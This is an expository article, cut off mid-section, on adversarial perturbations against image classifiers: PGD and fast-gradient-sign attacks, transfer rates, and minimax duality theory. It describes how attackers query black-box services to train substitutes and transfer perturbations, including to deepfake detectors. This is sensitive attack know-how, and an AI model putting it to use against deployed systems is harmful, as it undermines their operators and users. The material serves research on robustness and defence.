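# Transfer of Adversarial Perturbations Between Classifiers, and the Difficulty of Computing Optimal Attacks

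## Adversarial perturbations and how they transfer

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a classifier misclassifies it. A classifier is any rule that assigns inputs to classes, such as a neural network that labels photographs or a program that sorts real faces from faked ones. The change to an image can be so slight that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier labels the original correctly and the altered copy (the adversarial example) incorrectly. Often the same altered copy also fools a second classifier that the attacker never examined, which researchers call transfer. Transfer matters for security because an attacker who cannot inspect a system can build a substitute, compute perturbations on it, and try them on the real system.

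### The budget and the adversarial risk

The mathematics is simplest with two classes, −1 and +1. An input x is a list of numbers (for a grey-scale image, one number per pixel), and a classifier is a function f that turns x into a single number. If f(x) > 0, the classifier predicts +1; otherwise it predicts −1. The data distribution assigns a probability to every combination of input and true label, and the ordinary risk R(f) is the probability that the classifier predicts the wrong label.

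The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change h that the attacker may make to an input, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm of h is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel of an image by up to eight steps. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) explains that researchers use such budgets because nobody has labelled the altered images. They assume instead that a point close enough to a labelled one has the same label. He calls this setup a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but not relevant for most practical purposes.

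The adversarial risk is the error that remains when the attacker changes every input in the worst way within the budget. In the notation of Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, it is

R^ε(f) = ∫ sup{‖h‖ ≤ ε} 1[f(x+h) ≤ 0] dP₁(x) + ∫ sup{‖h‖ ≤ ε} 1[f(x+h) > 0] dP₀(x).

Here P₁ is the part of the data distribution with label +1, and P₀ is the part with label −1. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and "sup" takes the largest value over all permitted changes h. The first integral is the probability that an input has label +1 and some permitted change makes f predict −1. The second is the same probability with the labels swapped. The classifier f is fixed first, and the attacker then chooses h separately for each input, with full knowledge of f.

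An invented example shows how adversarial risk differs from ordinary risk. Suppose the possible inputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, each with probability 1/4, and the negative inputs have label −1 and the positive inputs have label +1. The classifier f(x) = x makes no errors on these inputs, but an attacker with a budget of 1.5 can move 1 to −0.5 and −1 to 0.5, so R^ε(f) = 1/2. The classifier f(x) = x − 1 has a higher ordinary risk, 1/4, because it mislabels the input 1. Its adversarial risk is also 1/4, since no change of up to 1.5 moves any of the other three points across its boundary. No classifier can have a lower adversarial risk, because the attacker can move both −1 and 1 to 0, where any classifier must mislabel one of them. The optimal adversarial risk, V, is the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach on a data distribution, so here V = 1/4.

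The attacker also makes the best classifier harder to find. Without an attacker, the best classifier simply predicts the more likely label at each point x. When an attacker can perturb x, the loss from a decision at x depends on the decisions at all points within reach of x, and Frank and Niles-Weed note that the best classifier can then no longer be found by minimising the loss at each point separately.

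### Surrogate losses, PGD and adversarial training

Practitioners train a network by minimising a surrogate loss, a function that stands in for the number of errors and is easier to optimise. A tiny adjustment to f usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so that number doesn't show which adjustment would help. Minimising it on a sample is also NP-hard in general (no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time).

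The exponential loss is one example. It equals e^(−α), where α is the true label multiplied by f(x), so α is positive when the prediction is right and large when it is right by a wide margin. The loss is about 0.14 at α = 2, 1 at α = 0, and about 7.4 at α = −2. It changes smoothly with f and never falls below the error count. Minimising it also leads to the right decisions when there is no attacker. At a point where the label is +1 with probability η, the value of f that minimises the expected loss is ½ ln(η/(1−η)), which is positive exactly when η exceeds one half.

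In the adversarial version of a surrogate risk, the attacker chooses h to maximize the loss rather than the error. This risk can agree less closely with the error count. Frank and Niles-Weed cite Meunier and colleagues' result that a family of surrogates used in practice is not "adversarially consistent", which means that a sequence of classifiers can approach the lowest possible adversarial surrogate risk without its adversarial risk approaching V.

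Attackers also use surrogate losses. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), searches for a permitted change to the input that raises a given network's loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used PGD with changes bounded in the ℓ∞ norm.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each coordinate whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Move every coordinate a small fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss.
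3. If the new point lies outside the budget, replace it with the nearest point inside. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, one round is x′ = Π(x + s·sign(∇L(x))), where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient, s the step size and Π the return to the allowed region. (The word "descent" in the name comes from treating the attack as a descent on the negative of the loss.)

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of full size ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived it from linear models in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, then shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. This effect grows with n while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε, so many invisible changes can add up to a large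 one. For logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, this single step is the most damaging attack possible for a given ℓ∞ size. There is no such guarantee for a deep network, and PGD may find a change that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

In adversarial training, an attack such as PGD perturbs a batch of training inputs to fool the classifier in its current state, and the training step then lowers the classifier's loss on the perturbed batch. In an early version that used the one-step attack, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a network's error on inputs perturbed this way from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits.

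### Measuring transfer

The attacker computes a perturbation on the source classifier and tries it on the target classifier. The attacker knows the source completely and, in the strictest setting, knows nothing about the target's parameters and cannot query it. The transfer rate is the share of perturbations made on the source that also fool the target, but it depends on which inputs are counted. The invented figures below describe two targets given the same 1,000 perturbed inputs, assuming that any input a target misclassified before the attack stays misclassified afterwards.

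| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 100 | 400 |
| Right before, wrong after | 180 | 120 |
| Right before and after | 720 | 480 |
| Transfer rate over all 1,000 inputs | 28% | 52% |
| Transfer rate over inputs the target first got right | 20% (180 of 900) | 20% (120 of 600) |

For both A and B, the perturbations caused errors on a fifth of the inputs that the target had classified correctly. B looks almost twice as vulnerable as A over all inputs only because it makes more mistakes without any attacker.

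Published work follows both rules. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, count only inputs that the target classified correctly beforehand, to separate failures caused by the attack from existing errors. A large benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divides the number of misclassified adversarial examples by the total number of adversarial examples. Adding momentum (a running average of past gradients) to the benchmark's attack raises the rate from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16, an ordinary network, but only from 39.7% to 40.6% on an adversarially trained target. A rate that barely changes under a better attack probably includes many errors that the target makes on unperturbed images, but confirming this would require the target's error rate on those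 images. The source classifier's behaviour can also distort the rate, so *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines it as a conditional probability, arguing that a joint probability would mix in the accuracy of both classifiers and the attack's success on the source.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that a budget of 16/255 per pixel, which is common in this field, may spoil so much of an image's content that unrelated classifiers all do worse on it. They mainly use 4/255 for attacks that aim for any wrong answer, and they compare systems on inputs that every system classifies correctly before the attack.

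Even a carefully defined transfer rate applies to only one attack and one choice of source. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors of faked faces and tested perturbations made on each one against all the others, with a budget of 8/255. Averaged over sources, the mean rate was 7.21% for one attack and 19.52% for another. The mean rate rose to 64.48% when they took the most successful combination of source and attack for each image, excluding sources that shared the target's architecture or had been trained on all of the faked images in the target's training data. An attacker could find these combinations only by observing the target's answers, but the result shows that an average over sources can be far lower than the rate for the best combinations.

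### Early history

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was the first paper to report transfer. The researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained two small networks with different architectures on the first half and a third small network on the second. Each network misclassified about 2% of clean test images. The researchers then searched for the smallest change to each test image that would fool one of the first-half networks. The changed images raised the error rate of the other first-half network to 26.2% and that of the second-half network to 5.9%, while random noise of similar size left both below 3%. When the researchers enlarged the same perturbations by about 40% on average, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the larger size still had almost no effect. These figures include the networks'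 ordinary errors, which make up a large share of only the 5.9%. Battista Biggio and colleagues had published gradient-based attacks earlier in 2013, but Goodfellow credits Szegedy's group with the first observation of transfer.

Three years later, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found transfer between different kinds of learning algorithm. They too used MNIST, and perturbed images to fool a logistic regression model. A support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin, misclassified 91.43% of these images, and a decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of yes-or-no tests, misclassified 87.42%. A deep network was less vulnerable. Its error ranged from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on which model was used to compute the perturbations, and was highest when they were computed on the deep network itself. The allowed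 perturbation was large by later standards, a quarter of the full range from black to white for the attack on logistic regression. They also attacked image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without seeing their parameters. They sent each service 800 queries, trained a logistic regression substitute on the answers, and used it to perturb images. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the perturbed images and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

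### Why transfer might be expected

Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed in 2014 that perturbations transfer because networks behave much like linear models, and models that learn the same task arrive at similar weights, so a direction that harms one tends to harm another. As evidence, they compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier on adversarial examples that fooled both, and found that the two predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. They granted that this did not account for every shared mistake. Frank and Niles-Weed's analysis suggests that adversarial examples are a property of the data distribution more than of any particular classifier. Their complementary slackness theorem, a companion to their minimax theorem, establishes that certain attacks are the strongest possible against every function that minimises the adversarial surrogate risk. They think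 this might explain why perturbations tend to transfer between trained networks. Their result raises the questions of whether an attack that is optimal against one classifier must also work on others with a similar adversarial risk, and whether anyone can compute such an attack.

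## Two meanings of "optimal attack"

An attack can be optimal against one classifier and harmless to another, even when both classifiers have the lowest possible adversarial risk. Whether an optimal attack must transfer therefore depends on what "optimal" means, especially on whether the attacker chooses it before or after seeing the classifier.

Game theory treats this as a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other side's gain. The defender chooses a classifier f. The attacker chooses an attack a, a rule that gives every labelled input a destination within the budget ε. Let r(f, a) be the resulting error of f. If the defender has to choose first, the lowest error that the defender can secure is

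inf_f sup_a r(f, a).

Here "inf" takes the lowest value over all classifiers, and "sup" now runs over all attacks. The inner part, sup_a r(f, a), is the adversarial risk R^ε(f), so the whole expression equals V, the optimal adversarial risk. An attack that reaches the inner maximum for a given f is a best-response attack on f. If the attacker has to choose first, the highest error that the attacker can guarantee is

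sup_a inf_f r(f, a).

An attack that reaches this maximum is a minimax attack. The sup-inf value never exceeds V, because the player who chooses second knows the opponent's choice. When the two values are equal (strong duality), every classifier has a risk of at least V under a minimax attack. An optimal classifier has adversarial risk V, so no attack can raise its risk above V, and the minimax attack is therefore also a best response to every optimal classifier.

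PGD run on a single network searches for a best response to that network, whereas a minimax attack depends only on the data and the budget.

### Two examples on a line

In Example 1, ε = 1. Half of the probability lies at 0 with label −, and half lies at 1.5 with label +. Classifier f predicts + above 1, and classifier g predicts + at 0.5 and above. The attacker can move both inputs to any point between 0.5 and 1, where every classifier must mislabel one of them, so V = 1/2. Both f and g reach this minimum, but f is vulnerable only at the + input and g only at the − input.

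| Attack | Error of f | Error of g |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both inputs alone | 0 | 0 |
| Move only the + input, to 0.6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Move only the − input, to 0.6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Move both inputs to 0.75 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Moving only the + input is a best response to f and does not affect g. Moving both inputs to 0.75 is a minimax attack and gives every classifier an error of exactly 1/2. The two attacks are equally good against f, so an attacker who has only f has no reason to prefer the one that also harms g.

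The minimax attack guarantees a certain amount of error, but it doesn't guarantee that the same perturbed input fools both classifiers. At 0.75, f mislabels the + input and g mislabels the − input. The transfer rate from f to g, measured over the perturbed inputs that fool f, is therefore zero, even though both classifiers' losses are as high as possible.

Frank and Niles-Weed do not keep the two meanings separate when they apply their theorem to neural networks. They expect an optimal attack against a minimiser of the adversarial surrogate risk to succeed against any network whose risk is about as low. Their theorem supports this only if "optimal attack" means a minimax attack. With the exponential loss in Example 1, the constant function 0 has an adversarial surrogate risk of 1, which is the minimum. Every attack on a constant function is a best response, including leaving the inputs unchanged.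 The function that equals −5 below 0.5, 0 from 0.5 to 1, and 5 above 1 also has the minimum risk of 1, but leaving the inputs unchanged gives it a loss of only about 0.007.

In Example 2, two classifiers have equal adversarial risks that are not optimal. The budget is still 1, but the − input lies at 0 and the + input at 3, each with probability 1/2. The inputs are too far apart for the attacker to bring them together, so a classifier that predicts + above 1.5 and − elsewhere has an adversarial risk of 0, and V = 0. Classifiers c₁ and c₂ follow this rule, except that c₁ also predicts + in a narrow interval around 0.95, and c₂ in a narrow interval around −0.95. An attacker can move the − input into either interval, so both classifiers have an adversarial risk of 1/2, but no single perturbation fools both. Since V = 0, a minimax attack guarantees nothing here. Two networks with similar adversarial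 risks may be in the same position if both are far from optimal.

### An attacker who pays for every change

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argue in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that there is "no free lunch for transferable attacks", meaning that an attack meant for any classifier will always be weaker than one tailored to a given classifier. They derive this from the absence of a pure Nash equilibrium, which would be a pair (f, a) of a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attack that are best responses to each other.

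Their attacker must stay within a budget and maximises r(f, a) − λΩ(a), where λ lies between 0 and 1. The penalty Ω(a) is either the share of inputs moved or the average distance of the moves. The proof assumes that both labels occur throughout the input space. For the penalty on the share of inputs moved, the proof is as follows.

1. Take any classifier f and look at the strip of inputs that f labels + and that lie within reach of its boundary. The attacker moves every input with true label + out of this strip and across the boundary.
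2. The attacker leaves the − inputs in the strip where they are. f already mislabels them, so moving them would cost something and gain nothing.
3. Only − inputs now remain in the strip, so the defender would do better to label the strip −. Hence f is not the best classifier against the best response to f, and no equilibrium exists.

Pinot and colleagues infer from the lack of an equilibrium that sup-inf is always strictly below inf-sup in this game. This inference needs a further condition, because a game can also lack an equilibrium when the two values are equal but no strategy reaches them. The penalty does create a strict gap in Example 1. Suppose the attacker's score is reduced by λ times the share of inputs moved, with λ below 1/2. Against f, the attacker scores (1−λ)/2 by moving only the + input, and no deterministic classifier can hold the attacker to less. An attacker who chooses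 first must move both inputs to guarantee any error, and so scores only 1/2 − λ. With λ = 0.2, the tailored attack scores 0.4 and the attack that works on every classifier scores 0.3.

Both attacks cause the same error, and the minimax attack scores lower only because it moves twice as many inputs. Moving the − input adds no error against f, but the attack needs that move to work on g. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that without the penalty their game can have an equilibrium. In their illustration, each class follows a bell curve on the line. The attacker pushes every input towards the boundary as far as the budget allows, and the best boundary stays where it was. They call this equilibrium trivial and the attacker unrealistic, since someone attacking a self-driving car would have to alter every image its camera might receive.

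Whether the penalty belongs in the game depends on the attack being modeled. Most transfer experiments set a budget and count errors, so they don't penalize unnecessary changes within that budget. A penalty on distance better suits attacks that look for the smallest change that fools a given network. Under that penalty, the attacker moves an input only as far as the attacked classifier's boundary, which may not be far enough to cross another classifier's boundary. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that enlarging minimal perturbations greatly increased transfer, although enlarging them also amounted to a larger budget.

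### Why later work found equilibria

Later papers did find equilibria under different rules. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) proved that a pure equilibrium exists for two classes when the attacker has a budget but no penalty. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) let both sides choose at random and showed that the value of the game is then the same whichever side moves first.

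| | Attacker | Defender | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Budget and penalty; one destination per input | One classifier, given by the sign of a continuous function | No equilibrium |
| Pydi and Jog | Budget only; may divide an input's probability among several destinations | One classifier, with any decision region; two classes | Equilibrium |
| Meunier and colleagues | Budget only; may divide an input's probability among several destinations | Random choice from a given family of classifiers | Equal values; an equilibrium, at least approximately |

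Pinot and colleagues keep the budget on each input and add a penalty. Pydi and Jog attribute the contrast with Pinot and colleagues to this penalty, but describe it as replacing the budget. The defender's freedom to use any decision region also matters. In Example 2, where the defender can choose only c₁ or c₂, the defender's error is 1/2 when choosing first and 0 when choosing after a deterministic attacker, so there is no pure equilibrium even without a penalty.

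Random choice closes this gap. A randomised classifier, or mixture, draws one classifier from a family for each input. The attacker knows the probabilities but not which classifier is drawn. If the defender uses c₁ and c₂ with equal probability, any perturbation of the − input works at most half the time, and the error falls to 1/4. If the attacker sends the − input to 0.95 or −0.95 with equal probability, each classifier's error is also 1/4. Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium. The attack works on both classifiers but is only half as strong as an attack tailored to one of them, so transfer weakens the attack even without any penalty.

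Meunier and colleagues prove the general result for any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, which the error count satisfies for networks with continuous activation functions. The attacker always has an optimal strategy. The defender has an optimal mixture if the family is finite, and can otherwise get arbitrarily close to the optimum. So for every such family, a single randomised attack gives each member a loss at least as high as the best mixture's worst-case loss.

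Their own example has a − input at 0 with probability 1/2 and + inputs at −1 and 1 with probability 1/4 each, and the attacker's budget is 1. Classifier f₁ predicts + only below −1/2, and f₂ predicts + only above 1/2. An attacker can make either one misclassify everything, so each has an adversarial risk of 1. An equal mixture of f₁ and f₂ has a risk of 3/4, because the attacker must guess which way to move the − input. If the attacker always moves it to 1, the defender can switch to f₁ and cut the error to 1/2. If the attacker moves it to −1 or 1 with equal probability, the error stays at 3/4 whatever the defender does with f₁ and f₂. The mixture is useful only because the defender has no other classifiers, since one that always predicts + has an adversarial risk of 1/2.

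The attacker may need randomness even when the defender can choose any classifier. Suppose the budget in this example is 0.75 instead of 1. A deterministic attacker can bring the − input together with only one of the + inputs, which guarantees an error of 1/4. An attacker who sends the − input to −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, and moves each + input to the nearer of these points, guarantees an error of 1/2, which equals V. Randomising helps only an attacker who chooses first. Meunier and colleagues show that one well-chosen destination per input does just as much damage against a known classifier, randomised or not.

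### When a mixture beats every single classifier

Pinot and colleagues also showed that, for any deterministic classifier in their penalised game, some mixture does better. They build this mixture by combining the classifier with the defender's best response to the optimal attack on it. In Example 1, an equal mixture of f and g limits the attacker to 1/2 − λ, which closes the gap exactly.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained one network adversarially, trained a second on images perturbed to fool the first, and used the second a fifth of the time. Under a PGD attack adapted to mixtures, with a budget of 8/255, the mixture's accuracy was 55%, against 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. On unperturbed images, its accuracy was slightly lower, 80% against 83%. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four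 networks with the same budget and reported an improvement of more than 1% over adversarial training, but training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Both results may overstate the benefit, because the best attack on a mixture is hard to compute.

In theory, a mixture of classifiers improves on the average robustness of its members only to the extent that perturbations fail to transfer between them. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) measures this benefit with the matching penny gap. For a given input, the gap is the probability of drawing a classifier that some permitted perturbation can fool, minus the highest probability of error that any single perturbation can cause. It is zero when one perturbation fools every vulnerable classifier in the mixture. The adversarial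 risk of a mixture equals the average adversarial risk of its members minus the average gap over the data. In Example 2, the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 at the − input and 0 at the + input, so the average gap is 1/4 and the mixture's risk is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

For two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove that some deterministic classifier is at least as robust as any given mixture. It predicts + wherever the mixture's probability of predicting + exceeds a suitable threshold. In Example 2, predicting + only where both c₁ and c₂ do removes both mistakes and brings the risk to 0. But the new classifier may lie outside the original family. In one of their examples, with four data points, no linear classifier has an adversarial risk below 1/3, but an equal mixture of two linear classifiers reaches 1/4. A mixture has no advantage when the family already contains every classifier built from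 unions and intersections of its members' decision regions. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that results for unrestricted classifiers do not apply directly to networks with a fixed number of layers.

With more than two classes, a mixture can beat every deterministic classifier even when the defender may use any decision region. Take three equally likely inputs with different labels at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9, and an ℓ2 budget of 1. The attacker can bring any two of the inputs together but not all three. A deterministic classifier can protect at most one of them, so its adversarial risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels wherever two inputs can meet has a risk of 1/2. A minimax attack, which is chosen in advance, can therefore guarantee a risk of at most 1/2, less than an attack tailored to any deterministic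 classifier can achieve. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) notes that the theory for two classes gives only limited insight into such cases, and uses graph theory to study them for discrete data.

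## The minimax theorem and what it proves about transfer

With two classes and no penalty on the attacker, strong duality holds. Pydi and Jog proved this for the error count, and Frank and Niles-Weed extended it to the surrogate losses that practitioners minimise. The theorem also limits how far the minimax attack can fall short against a nearly optimal classifier.

### Attacks as shifted distributions

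A classifier's error depends only on the perturbed inputs and their labels, so Frank and Niles-Weed represent an attack by two new distributions, P₁′ for the inputs with label +1 and P₀′ for the inputs with label −1. The attack is within the budget if the attacker can turn each original distribution into the new one without moving any input further than ε.

The W∞ distance expresses this condition. For two distributions Q and Q′ with the same total probability, it is

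W∞(Q, Q′) = inf_γ ess sup ‖x − x′‖.

Here γ is a coupling, a plan for how much probability goes from each point x to each point x′. "Ess sup" is the length of the longest move in the plan, ignoring moves with probability zero, and "inf" takes the smallest such length over all plans. The attacker may choose any P₁′ and P₀′ with W∞(P₁, P₁′) ≤ ε and W∞(P₀, P₀′) ≤ ε. In Example 1, moving both inputs to 0.75 shifts each class by a W∞ distance of 0.75, which is within the budget of 1.

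A related distance, W₁, limits only the average move. Pydi and Jog (2019) proved in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* that an attacker under this looser limit is at least as strong. In Example 2, where the inputs lie at 0 and 3 and the budget is 1, V is 0. If the budget limited only the average move, the attacker could send two thirds of each class to 1.5 and guarantee an error of 1/3.

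The following identity connects these distributions to the adversarial risk. Write S(g)(x) for the largest value that a function g takes within distance ε of x. Then

∫ S(g) dQ = sup{W∞(Q, Q′) ≤ ε} ∫ g dQ′.

On the left, the attacker finds the worst destination for each input separately, while on the right the attacker chooses a whole distribution at once. No permitted distribution can do more damage than sending every input to its worst destination, and sending every input to a nearly worst one can get arbitrarily close to that damage. A classifier's adversarial risk is therefore its ordinary risk on the worst pair (P₀′, P₁′).

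### Weak duality

Let φ be a surrogate loss, such as the exponential loss, and let R_φ^ε(f) be the adversarial surrogate risk of f. Let V_φ be the lowest value of R_φ^ε(f) over all functions f. Frank and Niles-Weed first derive a lower bound on V_φ.

1. By the identity above, V_φ = inf_f sup_{P₀′, P₁′} [∫ φ(f) dP₁′ + ∫ φ(−f) dP₀′].
2. Swapping "inf" and "sup" makes the attacker choose first, which cannot raise the value.
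3. Once the attacker has chosen, the defender faces an ordinary classification problem on the perturbed data, and can solve it separately at each point. Let η′(x) be the probability that a perturbed input at x has label +1. The lowest expected loss at x is C*_φ(η′(x)), where C*_φ(η) = inf_α [ηφ(α) + (1−η)φ(−α)].
4. Adding up over all points gives R̄_φ(P₀′, P₁′) = ∫ C*_φ(η′) d(P₀′ + P₁′), and therefore

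V_φ ≥ sup R̄_φ(P₀′, P₁′),

where the supremum covers all attacks within the budget.

This inequality is weak duality. The right-hand side, called the dual problem, contains no classifier, so the attacker can in principle solve it from the data and the budget alone. For the error count, C*(η) = min(η, 1−η), and for the exponential loss, C*_φ(η) = 2√(η(1−η)). Both are 0 when the label at a point is certain and largest when the two labels are equally likely. The attacker therefore tries to mix the two classes as thoroughly as the budget allows.

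Every permitted attack, optimal or not, gives a lower bound on adversarial risk. If an attack has R̄ = 0.1 for the error count, no classifier of any architecture has an adversarial risk below 0.1.

### Strong duality and the existence of optimal attacks

Strong duality means that the best of these lower bounds equals V_φ. Pydi and Jog gave a concrete form of this result for the error count when the two labels are equally likely:

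V = ½ [1 − D_ε(p₀, p₁)].

p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of inputs within each class. To find D_ε, we match the inputs of one class with those of the other so that as many pairs as possible are at most 2ε apart. D_ε is the share of probability in the pairs that are still further apart. The attacker can move both inputs of a close pair to their midpoint, where any classifier must mislabel one of them. In Example 1 the inputs are 1.5 apart and 2ε is 2, so D_ε = 0 and V = 1/2. In Example 2 they are 3 apart, so D_ε = 1 and V = 0. Pydi and Jog credit Bhagoji and colleagues with a similar formula from the same year.

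Pydi and Jog's later paper covered unequal classes and proved that an optimal classifier and an optimal attack both exist. Frank and Niles-Weed then proved that

inf_f R_φ^ε(f) = max R̄_φ(P₀′, P₁′)

for any non-negative loss φ that never increases with α, approaches 0 as α grows, and meets a mild continuity condition. The data may follow any distribution, whereas the earlier theorem, as they restate it, required the data to have a density. A density rules out data concentrated on a finite set of points, such as the line examples. In Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, the same two researchers removed that requirement for the error count as well.

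The standard tool for such a proof, the Fenchel–Rockafellar duality theorem, applies to convex problems, but the adversarial surrogate risk is not convex when φ isn't. Their proof gets around this in three stages.

1. They replace φ(f(x)) and φ(−f(x)) with two separate non-negative functions, h₁(x) and h₀(x). The only remaining link between them is that ηh₁(x) + (1−η)h₀(x) must be at least C*_φ(η) for every η between 0 and 1. Every classifier f supplies such a pair, so this relaxed problem has a minimum no higher than V_φ.
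2. The relaxed problem is convex. Fenchel–Rockafellar duality shows that its minimum equals the maximum of R̄_φ, and that some attack reaches this maximum. They prove this first for data in a bounded region.
3. From an optimal attack for the exponential loss, they construct a function η̂(x), which gives the probability of label +1 at x among the attacked inputs and also assigns values to points that the attack never uses. Choosing f*(x) to minimise the expected loss at η̂(x) gives a genuine classifier that reaches the relaxed minimum. The relaxation therefore did not lower the value.

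The function η̂ does not depend on the loss φ. For the exponential loss, f*(x) = ½ ln(η̂(x)/(1−η̂(x))), and other losses convert the same η̂ into different scores. The score may be infinite where η̂ is 0 or 1. A single attack is also optimal for every loss the theorem covers. Neither the network nor the loss determines this attack, which supports Frank and Niles-Weed's view that adversarial examples are a property of the data distribution.

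The optimal attack may have to divide an input's probability among several destinations, as in the three-point example with budget 0.75. Frank and Niles-Weed point out that, by earlier results of Jylhä, each input can go to a single destination if the data has a density and the norm is one such as ℓ2. They leave open whether this also holds for the ℓ∞ norm, the most common one in experiments.

Whether the attacker has a best response to a fixed function depends on the function and on which attacks are allowed. In *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, Bungert and Schmitt (2026) write the adversarial risk as the ordinary risk plus ε times a term that measures the attacker's contribution. They represent an attack on a fixed function as a random walk that takes each input to a random point within the budget. For continuous functions, some random walk attains the maximum. For functions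 that are bounded but not necessarily continuous, their second duality formula uses a smaller set of attacks, and usually none of them attains it.

### Complementary slackness

Let P₁* and P₀* be the class distributions after an attack, let P* be their sum, and let η*(x) be the probability of label +1 at x under P*. Frank and Niles-Weed's complementary slackness theorem states that f* minimises the adversarial surrogate risk and (P₀*, P₁*) maximises R̄_φ exactly when two conditions hold:

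1. ∫ φ(f*) dP₁* = ∫ S(φ(f*)) dP₁ and ∫ φ(−f*) dP₀* = ∫ S(φ(−f*)) dP₀.
2. η*φ(f*) + (1−η*)φ(−f*) = C*_φ(η*) at all points that P* reaches, except on a set of probability zero.

Condition 1 means the attack is a best response to f*, because it makes the loss in each class as high as the budget permits. Condition 2 means f* is a best response to the attack, because no other score has a lower expected loss on the attacked data.

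Both conditions follow from strong duality. The adversarial risk of f* is at least its loss under the attack, and its loss under the attack is at least R̄_φ(P₀*, P₁*). If f* and the attack are both optimal, the adversarial risk and R̄_φ(P₀*, P₁*) both equal V_φ, so the loss under the attack also equals V_φ.

The theorem applies to every pair of optima, so a minimax attack meets both conditions with every minimiser. A best response to one minimiser need not be a minimax attack, because it only has to satisfy condition 1. In Example 1, leaving the inputs unchanged is a best response to the constant function 0, but it violates condition 2. The labels are then certain at both points, so the lowest expected loss is 0, whereas the constant function has an exponential loss of 1.

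### How much a near-optimal classifier must lose

Strong duality also gives a bound for classifiers that are not quite optimal. The following is a derivation from the theorem for the error count, not a result that Frank and Niles-Weed state in this form. Let a* be a minimax attack, and let g be any classifier with R^ε(g) ≤ V + δ. Then

V ≤ r(g, a*) ≤ R^ε(g) ≤ V + δ.

The first inequality holds because a minimax attack causes an error of at least V for every classifier, and the second because no attack within the budget can cause an error above the adversarial risk. The error of g under a* is therefore within δ of the highest error that any attack within the budget can cause for g. The attacker needs no information about g's architecture, training or parameters.

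The same chain of inequalities holds for a surrogate loss, with V_φ in place of V. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) use it in a proof, where they also treat the two classes separately. The attack's loss in each class is at most the worst possible loss, and the shortfalls in the two classes add up to at most δ.

This makes precise the paper's informal claim that an optimal attack against a minimiser f* should also succeed against a network g with a similar risk. A minimax attack raises g's surrogate loss to within δ of its maximum. This bound does not follow if we know only that an attack is a best response to f*, because the definition of a best response involves neither g nor condition 2.

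The attack achieves at least V/(V+δ) of the greatest possible error, so the bound is weaker when V is small relative to δ. With δ = 0.03, this fraction is 91% for V = 0.3 but only 25% for V = 0.01. If V = 0, the bound does not guarantee any errors.

V also includes errors that the attacker does not cause. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives an example in which the inputs lie in two intervals separated by at least 2ε. The label is +1 with probability 3/4 on the right-hand interval and 1/4 on the left-hand interval. Here V is 1/4, and an optimal attack leaves every input where it is, so the guaranteed errors all come from uncertain labels. In general, a minimax attack raises the error of g by at least V − R(g), so it guarantees additional errors only when V exceeds g's ordinary risk.

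### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose that the two labels are equally likely, and that inputs follow the normal distribution N(μ, I) for label +1 and N(−μ, I) for label −1. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and have variance 1. Let μ have norm 2, let the ℓ2 budget be 1, and let u be the unit vector in the direction of μ. Q(t) denotes the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

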